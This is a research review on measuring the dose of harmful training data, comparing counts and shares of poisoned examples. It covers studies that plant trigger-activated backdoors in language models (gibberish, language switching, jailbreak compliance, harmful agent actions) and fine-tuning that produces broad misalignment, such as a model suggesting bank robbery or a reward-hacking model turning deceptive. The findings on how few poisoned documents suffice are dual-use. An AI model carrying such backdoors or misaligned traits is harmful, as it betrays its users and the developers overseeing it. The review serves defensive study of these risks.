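# Absolute and proportional dose in data poisoning and narrow fine-tuning

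## How can the dose of harmful training data be measured?

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of examples in a model's training data to make the model do something its developer did not intend. Bad examples can also get in by accident, as when a company trains a chatbot on careless answers, and may lead to much the same trouble. Either way, the developer needs to know how much bad data causes harm. Researchers measure this in two ways. Those who study hidden triggers have recently counted examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were needed for models of very different sizes. Those who study broader changes in a model's character mostly give percentages. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), for example, varies the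 proportion of wrong answers in a set of 6,000. Comparing a count with a percentage requires knowing how large the dataset was and how many times the model went through it.

### How a model learns from examples

A language model uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. To train it, a program takes a batch of examples, measures the error in the model's predictions, changes the weights slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next batch. Each change is a training step, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a training set of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch.

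Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast, general collection. Google gives the example of all the pages of English-language Wikipedia. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions, and typically takes hundreds or thousands of examples. Narrow fine-tuning trains a finished model further on only one kind of task or answer, such as 6,000 replies about car maintenance.

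Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation in a large model. To reduce this, Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000. Many experiments on harmful data use LoRA, so two studies that report the same dose may have trained very different numbers of weights.

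### Backdoors and broad traits

A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An odd phrase, for example, might make the model produce gibberish or comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues built both kinds of backdoor. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears.

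A broad trait is a disposition that a model shows on many prompts unrelated to its training task. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad answer becomes broadly harmful. For example, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

One explanation relies on the idea of a persona, a character with consistent traits that the model can adopt and that shapes its answers across topics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because it has to predict text by and about all sorts of people. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Each new training answer then shifts the assistant towards the sort of character who would give that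 answer, and someone who slips security holes into a customer's code would probably give bad advice on other matters too. Wang and colleagues propose that strengthening a bad persona lowers the training error, because it makes the bad training answers more probable, and that the persona's other habits become stronger as a result.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) define conditional misalignment as misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data. It falls between a backdoor and a broad trait. For instance, a model fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes might behave badly only when a question mentions the sea.

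### The quantities

A harmful example is a training example meant to induce, or found to induce, the unwanted behaviour or trait. It is usually called a poisoned example when someone has planted it deliberately or tied it to a trigger. A clean example does not show or carry the behaviour, though it may look harmful, as when a dangerous request is followed by a refusal. Poisoned examples can also look harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses poisoned examples that contain only lists of numbers, written by a model instructed to answer in German.

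Following their notation, let a training set contain n_p harmful and n_c clean examples, and let B be the batch size and E the number of epochs. The rest follows:

- total examples: N = n_p + n_c
- share of harmful examples: f = n_p / N
- training steps: S = N × E / B
- expected harmful examples per batch: B × f
- total harmful exposures: n_p × E

The absolute dose is the number of harmful examples in the training data, n_p, and the proportional dose is their share of the data, f = n_p / N, where N is the total number of examples. Exposures count repeats, so an example that the model sees in ten epochs counts ten times. Over E epochs with batch size B, the number of exposures equals the number of steps times the average number of harmful examples per batch, or (N × E / B) × (B × n_p / N) = n_p × E. The amount of clean data and the batch size therefore don't change the number of exposures,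 only how thinly they are spread over the run.

If a training set of 6,000 examples contains 300 harmful ones, the harmful share is 5%. With a batch size of 4, one epoch takes 1,500 steps, and each batch contains 0.2 harmful examples on average. If the same 300 examples are in a set of 60,000, the share falls to 0.5%, the epoch takes 15,000 steps, and the average falls to 0.02 per batch. In both cases, the model trains on each of the 300 harmful examples once.

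Batch size affects how many weight updates include harmful examples. With batches of 4, harmful examples seldom share a batch, so the 300 appear in about 278 steps in the small set and 298 in the large one. With batches of 128, the small set gives 47 steps, nearly all of which contain several harmful examples, while the large set gives 469, of which about 222 contain at least one. Both sets have the same number of harmful examples, but at this batch size almost five times as many updates include them in the large set.

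The dose also depends on the unit counted. An "example" in fine-tuning is a question with its answer, while in pretraining it is usually a document. Because documents differ in length, counting tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives a finer measure. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them amount to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion on which the largest model trained. Pretraining research often defines the dose in tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) defines it as the corrupted fraction of pretraining tokens and compares each poisoned model with a clean one that has the same token budget and training schedule.

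The harmful share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. Suppose the 5,700 clean answers in the small set run to 200 tokens each. The 300 harmful answers make up 5% of the examples whatever their length, but they make up 1.3% of the tokens if they are 50 tokens long and 11.6% if they are 500 tokens long. The token count also depends on which tokens the training error covers. Clarke and colleagues compute the error on the answer alone, so a long prompt adds nothing to the count. Below, "number" and "share" refer to examples unless the text mentions tokens.

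### The question, and four ways of asking it

Here, the strength of a trait is the percentage of test answers that show it. A measure of dose should be a quantity that, when held fixed, keeps the trait's strength fixed while other quantities change. If that quantity is the number of harmful examples, 300 should have the same effect in a dataset of 60,000 as in one of 6,000. If it is their share of the dataset, 300 in 6,000 should have the same effect as 3,000 in 60,000. If it is the number of exposures, 300 examples seen ten times each should have the same effect as 3,000 seen once. The number of training steps may also matter in its own right, and perhaps no single quantity determines the trait's strength. The answer may differ between backdoors and broad traits.

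Most experiments on dose follow one of four designs. In the table, each design starts from the run with 300 harmful examples in 6,000 and changes one thing by a factor of ten. The batch size is always 4, and arrows mark the values that change.

| Run | Number (n_p) | Share (f) | Steps (S) | Harmful per batch (B × f) | Exposures (n_p × E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: N = 6,000, one epoch | 300 | 5% | 1,500 | 0.2 | 300 |
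| (a) N fixed, share raised | 3,000 ↑ | 50% ↑ | 1,500 | 2 ↑ | 3,000 ↑ |
| (b) n_p fixed, 54,000 clean examples added, one epoch | 300 | 0.5% ↓ | 15,000 ↑ | 0.02 ↓ | 300 |
| (c) n_p fixed, 54,000 clean examples added, steps constant | 300 | 0.5% ↓ | 1,500 | 0.02 ↓ | 30 ↓ |
| (d) n_p fixed, ten epochs | 300 | 5% | 15,000 ↑ | 0.2 | 3,000 ↑ |

In **design (a)**, the experimenter keeps the total number of examples fixed and swaps clean ones for harmful ones. This is the common design in work on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, for example, mix correct and incorrect answers in different proportions in a set of 6,000. A 10% share then means 600 harmful examples and a 30% share means 1,800. With one epoch and batches of 4, either run would take 1,500 steps, so the number of steps cannot explain a difference between them. But the number of harmful examples, their share and the exposures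 to them all rise by the same factor, so the design cannot separate their effects. If a trait appeared at a 25% share, the threshold could be either the share or the count of 1,500 harmful examples. Adding harmful examples also removes clean ones, so part of any effect may come from having fewer clean examples.

In design (b), **dilution**, the experimenter keeps the number of harmful examples fixed and adds clean ones, which lowers the harmful share. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues vary the ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, training for one epoch in batches of 32. The number of training steps therefore grows with the data, from roughly 30 to over 3,100 for the ordinary examples alone. A trait that held steady under dilution would be evidence against share as the dose, unless the longer training made up for the lower share. If the trait weakened,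 the cause could be the lower share, or the additional clean steps could be gradually undoing what the harmful examples had taught.

The effect of dilution in pretraining is also hard to isolate because developers normally train larger models on more text. A larger model may learn more readily, which could hide a real effect of diluting the harmful data with more clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data for their size, which varies the amount of clean text while the model stays the same.

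**Design (c)** dilutes the harmful data while holding the number of training steps constant. In the table, this means stopping the diluted run after a tenth of an epoch, when the model has seen only about 30 of the 300 harmful examples. Lengthening the undiluted run instead is more useful. Clarke and colleagues add up to 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones and train for ten epochs in batches of 128, which raises the number of steps from about 400 to as many as 8,210. As a control, they train on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, which shows whether the extra steps by themselves would produce the trait. But the model then sees each poisoned example about 210 times, compared with ten times in the mixture.

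That mismatch follows from the arithmetic. Exposures equal S × B × f, so when steps and batch size are constant, exposures are strictly proportional to share, whatever data is used. Separating the two while keeping steps fixed requires changing the batch size. With batches of 40, the set of 60,000 takes 1,500 steps in one epoch, and the number of harmful examples, steps, harmful examples per batch and exposures all equal those of the starting run, while the share is lower. But if the update follows the average over the batch, as it usually does, each harmful example now has a weight of 1/40 instead of 1/4. Whether to call that a change of share or a change of batch size seems to me largely a matter of wording.

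**Design (d)** trains for more epochs on the same dataset. The number and share of harmful examples stay the same, while training steps and exposures to those examples increase together. This design can show that a dataset's composition alone does not determine the result, but not whether a change comes from repeating the harmful examples or from training longer overall. A similar design that takes less compute saves copies of the model during a single run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* does this every five steps over a 40-step epoch.

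In the first epoch of such a run, every step uses new examples, so the number of distinct harmful examples the model has been trained on rises with the number of steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the 40 steps make up exactly one epoch, so the step count also tracks the number of distinct examples. Further steps only repeat earlier examples from the second epoch onwards.

Comparing training runs can separate the effect of the number of distinct harmful examples from the effect of the number of exposures to them. Suppose one run trains for ten epochs on 6,000 examples, 300 of them harmful, and another trains for one epoch on 60,000 examples, 3,000 of them harmful. Both runs have the same share of harmful examples, 15,000 steps and 3,000 harmful exposures, but the second has ten times as many distinct harmful examples. Clarke and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison.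 They trained one group of models for one epoch on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean examples, and another for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, with about 8,200 steps in each case.

Runs with equal step counts can still differ in how much training they do, because the learning rate sets the size of each step and often falls during a run. If the rate falls to zero over ten epochs, it is still near its starting value at the end of the first epoch, when the rate in a one-epoch run would have reached zero. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) addresses this by using a constant rate of 0.0000375 for its longer runs, instead of one that falls linearly from 0.000075 to zero. The average rate over the first epoch is the same, but the longer runs continue at that rate from the second epoch on.

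## Does a backdoor need a fixed number of poisoned documents?

A simple backdoor needs a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents. In experiments that separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data, whether the backdoor forms depends on the number, and adding clean data makes little difference. The number needed varies with the behaviour, from a few dozen examples in some fine-tuning tests to many thousands of documents for an action that has to survive later training.

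### Counts and percentages before 2025

The first sign that a backdoor might need a fixed number of poisoned examples came from models that match images to captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained such models on 3 million captioned images, using a small patch on an image as the trigger. They measured a backdoor's strength by how much more similar the model's internal representations of two images became when both images carried the patch, and they trained eight models for each setting. With 300 poisoned images, the strength barely changed when they cut the dataset to as few as 50,000 images, which raised the poisoned share from 0.01% to 0.6%. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor kept its strength in datasets of up to a million images but weakened at two and three million.

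Carlini and Terzis suggested that above some threshold number of poisoned examples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. But a minimum share of around 0.005% would explain their runs equally well. The 300 images always made up at least 0.01% of the data. The 75 images made up 0.0075% of a dataset of one million, where the backdoor still worked, and 0.0038% of a dataset of two million, where it had weakened. Ruling out a minimum share would require a pair of runs in which the smaller share succeeds and the larger share fails.

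Researchers working on language models mostly reported percentages in these years, and one of their figures looks like good evidence that the share of poisoned data matters, rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor through the human feedback used to train a chatbot. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons before the backdoor reached the finished chatbot.

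That is a much larger share than any in the image experiments. But the dataset held roughly 42,500 comparisons, so 5% of it is about 2,100 examples. Rando and Tramèr varied the number of poisoned examples but not the size of the dataset, so their result is equally consistent with a required share of 5% and a required number of about 2,100.

Corrupting the reward model alone took far less poison. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut its accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Most of the dose was needed to carry the behaviour through the last stage, in which the chatbot writes its own answers and an attacker cannot choose them. Extra poisoned comparisons help there because the developer reuses their prompts, so the chatbot trains on more prompts that contain the trigger. If that stage lasts a set number of steps, a larger clean dataset would reduce how many of those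 prompts the chatbot sees, and the poisoned share could then matter for a reason that does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr also found that a smaller dose was enough when the model trained for more epochs or when the poison covered a single harmful topic, so 5% is not a fixed requirement.

Pretraining research also measured the dose as a percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage would require far more poisoned text for those models. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If a backdoor does require a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe from outsiders who can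 plant only a few hundred web pages.

### Pretraining from scratch

To test this, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended for making the best use of a given amount of computation. The corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Souly's team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual data, which gave 24 combinations of model size, dose and amount of data. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

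The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for text that a language model can predict well and high for random strings. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks ended with increases above 200.

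No model acquired a reliable backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250. The table gives the poisoned share of tokens in each case, calculated from the average document length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share with 100 documents (attack fails) | Share with 250 documents (attack succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
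| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

A minimum share of poisoned data cannot explain these results. The 600M model trained on half the data failed to learn the backdoor when 0.0028% of its training data was poisoned, while the 13B model learned it at 0.00016%, a share about 17 times smaller.

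That comparison changes the model's size along with the amount of clean text, and a larger model may learn more easily. The runs on half and double data keep the model's size fixed, and at each size a larger share of poisoned documents failed while a smaller share succeeded. In the 600M model, 100 documents failed at a share of 0.0028% and 250 succeeded at 0.0018%. In the 2B model, 100 failed at 0.00084% and 250 succeeded at 0.00053%.

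Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a plainer account with curves showing when each backdoor appears. In the 600M model, perplexity after the trigger starts to rise after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus is half, normal or double size. In the 2B model, it starts to rise after about 100 to 200, again at all three corpus sizes. In the 7B and 13B models, it starts to rise after around 100 to 125. The runs with 100 poisoned documents therefore ended at about the point where perplexity was starting to rise in the larger models.

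These curves also show that the required number of poisoned documents is only nearly constant, since the smallest model needed somewhat more than the largest. With 250 documents, the smallest model's perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7B and 13B models. With 500 documents, the increases for all four sizes were between about 355 and 460. The second 250 documents therefore did not make the final backdoor stronger in the larger models. For those models the dose worked like a threshold, and 250 documents was only slightly above the smallest model's threshold.

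The comparison across model sizes could still mask a modest effect of dilution. The half and double runs vary the amount of clean data by a factor of four, while the 13B model's corpus is about 22 times the size of the 600M model's. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that if clean text dampens the attack even slightly, larger models must be somewhat easier to poison, as Bowen and colleagues had reported for fine-tuning. Carlini and Terzis found a similar pattern with images. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million did in some runs, and one with 30 million did in every run.

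The experiments also stop at 13 billion parameters and, apart from the double-data runs, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, roughly seven times that ratio, and a gibberish backdoor formed when 0.01% of the data was poisoned. That is 21 million poisoned tokens, 50 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The run shows that a small model can still pick up a backdoor during very long training, but it doesn't establish whether 250 documents would have been enough.

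In all 72 runs, the model passed through its corpus once, so the number of poisoned documents equals the number of exposures to them. The result rules out the poisoned share of the corpus as the dose, but the dose could still be either the number of distinct poisoned documents or the number of exposures.

### A half-trained model that switches language

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to produce because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a more specific behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German and continue coherently. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from the halfway point. This closely reproduces the original conditions because the model's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, along with the state of the training program.

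They continued training for 300 steps in batches of 1,024 sequences, varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and recorded the attack success rate throughout. Runs with very different shares had similar success rates after the same number of poisoned examples. A run with a low share takes longer to reach a given number and includes many more clean examples along the way, so its success rate should have been lower at that point if clean examples interfered with learning. The main exception was that packing many poisoned examples into one batch raised the number needed, which has to do with training steps rather than clean data.

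The researchers also tested whether training on more clean text beforehand protects a model against a backdoor. They took copies of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each on up to ten batches of only poisoned examples, at the same learning rate. The backdoor reached a high success rate in all three copies after four batches, so four times as much clean training gave no protection.

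### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Because fine-tuning datasets are small, experiments can test a much wider range of dilution. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests except when the trigger was present. They varied the ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained five models for most combinations, and compared medians. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the ordinary data increased a hundredfold. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar-looking phrase.

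For every poisoned example, the researchers also included a dangerous request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are the clean examples most similar to the poisoned ones, but they never outnumbered them, because only the unrelated data grew. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor still works when the model is also trained on many harmless instructions, but it can't show what would happen if refusals outnumbered poisoned examples a hundred to one.

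A test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo fills part of the gap. The researchers used the company's public fine-tuning service to repeat the language-switching experiment with English question-and-answer pairs as the clean data. Each poisoned pair had the same sort of question with the trigger added and a German answer, so here the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the attack success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

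Because of cost, most doses at the largest scale had only one run each. The clean questions were also much more uniform than pretraining text. Still, if the requirement had been proportional, the largest dataset would have needed 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples, and noise between runs would not hide an increase that large.

The experiment with dangerous requests also included GPT-3.5-turbo. Dataset size again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model, so the cause could be the model's size, the learning rate or a method such as LoRA. The learning rate alone can change the number of poisoned examples needed several-fold. A figure such as "50 to 90 examples" therefore applies to one training setup. Other setups may need a different number, but that number also stays roughly constant as the clean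 data grows.

### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that relate the attack success rate to the number of poisoned examples, b, and the total number of examples, n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many formulas built from a few basic operations. From those with an average error below 0.01 on held-out data, they chose among the simplest. For the Llama experiment the result was:

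success = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b))

With no poisoned examples, the exponent is −1 and success is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.86, bringing it closer to zero. Since any number to the power of zero is 1, success climbs towards 0.86. Dataset size is only the base of this power, so its effect shrinks quickly as poisoned examples are added.

To find the dose for 80% success, set the left side to 0.8 and divide by 0.86, which gives n^(−(0.86^b)) = 0.930. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and changing the sign gives:

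0.86^b × ln n = 0.0723

For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91, so 0.86^b must equal 0.0105, and b is about 30. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51, so 0.86^b must equal 0.0063, and b is about 34. A hundred times more data raises the required number by three or four examples, while the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. A proportional rule starting from 30 in 1,000 would require 3,000 in 100,000.

The required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, n. Squaring n doubles ln n and adds only 4.6 poisoned examples. By this formula, a fine-tuning set of a million examples would need about 35 poisoned ones.

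That last figure lies outside the range of the data. Souly and colleagues warn against relying on such fits and describe the results as trends rather than laws. Many different functions behave alike over the range they studied, and adding or removing a few data points, or changing which operations the program may use, can change the formula it finds.

The equations' predictions support the warning. The Llama formula never predicts a success rate above 86%, yet one Llama model that the researchers examined more closely, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests. For the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, the published formula is (2/n)^(0.9^b). It predicts 80% success with 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000, but the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, because the constant 0.9 is given to only one digit and a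 value of 0.94 would give 54 and 63. With either value, the formula is a poor guide to the exact dose. Like the raw results, though, it shows that a hundredfold change in n has little effect.

The Pythia formula, (0.0047)^(0.37^b), does not include n. Its b seems to count whole poisoned batches, because the formula's value passes 80% when b is between three and four, which matches the test on the three saved copies.

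### Behaviours that need more

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours for a model, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for more complex ones, such as planting flaws in code. Two later studies tested backdoors that make a software agent take a harmful action.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, which varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. A backdoor counted as formed when its success rate reached 90%. None formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the training set, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Grouping the runs by poisoned share showed no steady trend. Backdoor formation again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but it took more than ten times as many as language switching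 did.

This study varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so it is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments, which covered a hundredfold range. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training errors were almost equal. The figure of 750 is therefore the bottom of a range in which some runs succeeded and others failed, rather than a reliable dose.

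The number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the behaviour, but the balance between poisoned and clean examples affected whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the behaviour showed it on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

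Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents in the pretraining data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, used clean data to turn each into a command-line agent, and then tested the agents. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent took the harmful action in at least one of 32 attempts. Even by this generous measure, 250 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0% at every model size, and 2,500 gave between 0% and 1.4%.

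The difference from the gibberish result is smaller than these counts suggest, because the documents were shorter. In the 4B model's corpus of 100 billion tokens, 50,000 documents made up 0.01%, or about 200 tokens each. At that length, 2,500 documents contain 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. So with a similar number of poisoned tokens, the gibberish backdoor was reliable in the pretrained model, but the agent's backdoor was almost absent after later training.

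The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closest to testing whether a fixed number works for this harder behaviour at some higher dose. Hu and colleagues put that number into corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens and trained a model of matching size on each. With a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor's success rates in the finished agents were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. These results fit neither a fixed-number rule, under which the three rates would be similar, nor a proportional rule, under which they would fall steadily as the corpus grew.

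I would not read much into that pattern, since each figure comes from one run. In the same study, three 4B models that differed only in their random seed ended anywhere from 3.8% to 20%. The 1.7B model also did worse on average with roughly ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus, even though their share had risen too. These experiments show that the dose for easy backdoors does not carry over to harder ones, but they are too noisy to show whether the harder ones depend on the number of poisoned documents or their share.

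Model size had a clearer effect. In the main experiment, all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for each. With an ordinary phrase as the trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the finished agents was 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

A dose that is enough to create a backdoor may not be enough for it to survive further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models whose language-switching backdoor worked almost perfectly and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been arranged among the batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three arrangements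 to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about which lasts longest. In a separate run, a model that had trained on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining lost the behaviour more and more slowly, and still showed some of it when pretraining finished.

In fine-tuning, clean data erased the backdoor more thoroughly. When the Llama model trained on all its poisoned examples first and on clean instructions afterwards, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero by 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples it had seen. The same amount of clean data barely weakened the backdoor when shuffled together with the poisoned examples, because the model kept seeing poisoned examples throughout training. With 50 of them among 100,000, the model sees one about every 2,000 examples and can relearn whatever the clean data has weakened.

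Developers train on a lot of clean data after pretraining, some of it meant to correct unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues imitated this with German questions answered in English. On GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, 100 of these corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 reduced it to almost zero, with or without general instruction training first.

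This test favours the defender, because the corrections target the behaviour that the attacker planted. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would target it only by luck. The researchers did not put the models with 250 poisoned documents through realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive safety training, but they planted those backdoors through fine-tuning. Bordt and Pawelczyk cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

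Hu and colleagues put their agents through a fuller version of the process, with instruction training on about 130,000 examples, then training on preferred answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. None of this clean data dealt with the planted action. At 0.1% poison, the 4B model's success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The backdoor survived, probably because nothing in post-training contradicted what the model had learned.

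At 0.1%, however, the poison amounts to about 500,000 documents. For the small doses, the study cannot show whether post-training removed a backdoor or none had formed. Testing the models right after pretraining does not settle this, because they had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent acts. At that point, even the heavily poisoned 4B models showed the behaviour on only 0.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. The rate rose to 13.1% after clean instruction training.

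## What share of harmful data produces broad misalignment?

The share varies with what researchers measured, what the harmful examples were about, and what kind of clean data was mixed in. Researchers have detected signs of broad misalignment when as little as 1% of the data was harmful, while some models showed none at 90%. Most of these experiments raise the number and the share of harmful examples together, so a threshold reported as a percentage may reflect the number of harmful examples rather than their share.

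### Wrong answers in sets of 6,000

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on sets of 6,000 examples, varying only the proportion of harmful examples. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and another mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice. They tested each model on 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

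Misalignment appeared when wrong health advice made up 25% of the fine-tuning data (1,500 answers), but insecure code had to make up 75% (4,500 examples) to have even a mild effect. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower limit, since earlier poisoning attacks worked with much smaller fractions.

The model's internal activity changed at a lower dose than its answers did. The researchers measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, some of which match recognisable kinds of text. The "toxic persona" feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models made such answers rarer. In both series, this feature was already substantially more active at a 5% share, or 300 bad examples, when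 the misalignment score was still 0%.

The trait may therefore grow steadily from small doses but appear to have a threshold, because the behavioural test shows little until the dose is larger. Suppose a judge rates how bad each answer is, the ratings follow a bell curve, and an answer counts as misaligned only if its rating is at least three standard deviations above the clean model's average. If training raises the average by half a standard deviation, 0.6% of answers count as misaligned. A rise of one standard deviation gives 2.3%, two give 16% and three give 50%.

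The feature doesn't measure only this trait, though. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests. A rise at 5% is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the model would give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used nearly the same design. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples for one epoch in batches of 4. The share of wrong examples ranged from 10% to 90% in coding, finance, health and law. Every domain except coding had separate runs for obvious and subtle errors. A judge model rated answers to questions outside the training domain from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). The "evil rate" is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5.

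| Wrong share | Wrong examples | Correct examples | Finance: obvious / subtle errors | Law: obvious / subtle errors | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 5,400 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 4,500 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 9.5% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 600 | 22.5% / 38.9% | 29.7% / 46.5% | 0% |

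The health results are missing here because the published health figures exactly duplicate the finance figures. According to the paper's abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data leaves moral alignment intact, but its discussion reports a tenfold rise in misaligned answers. The detailed results support the abstract.

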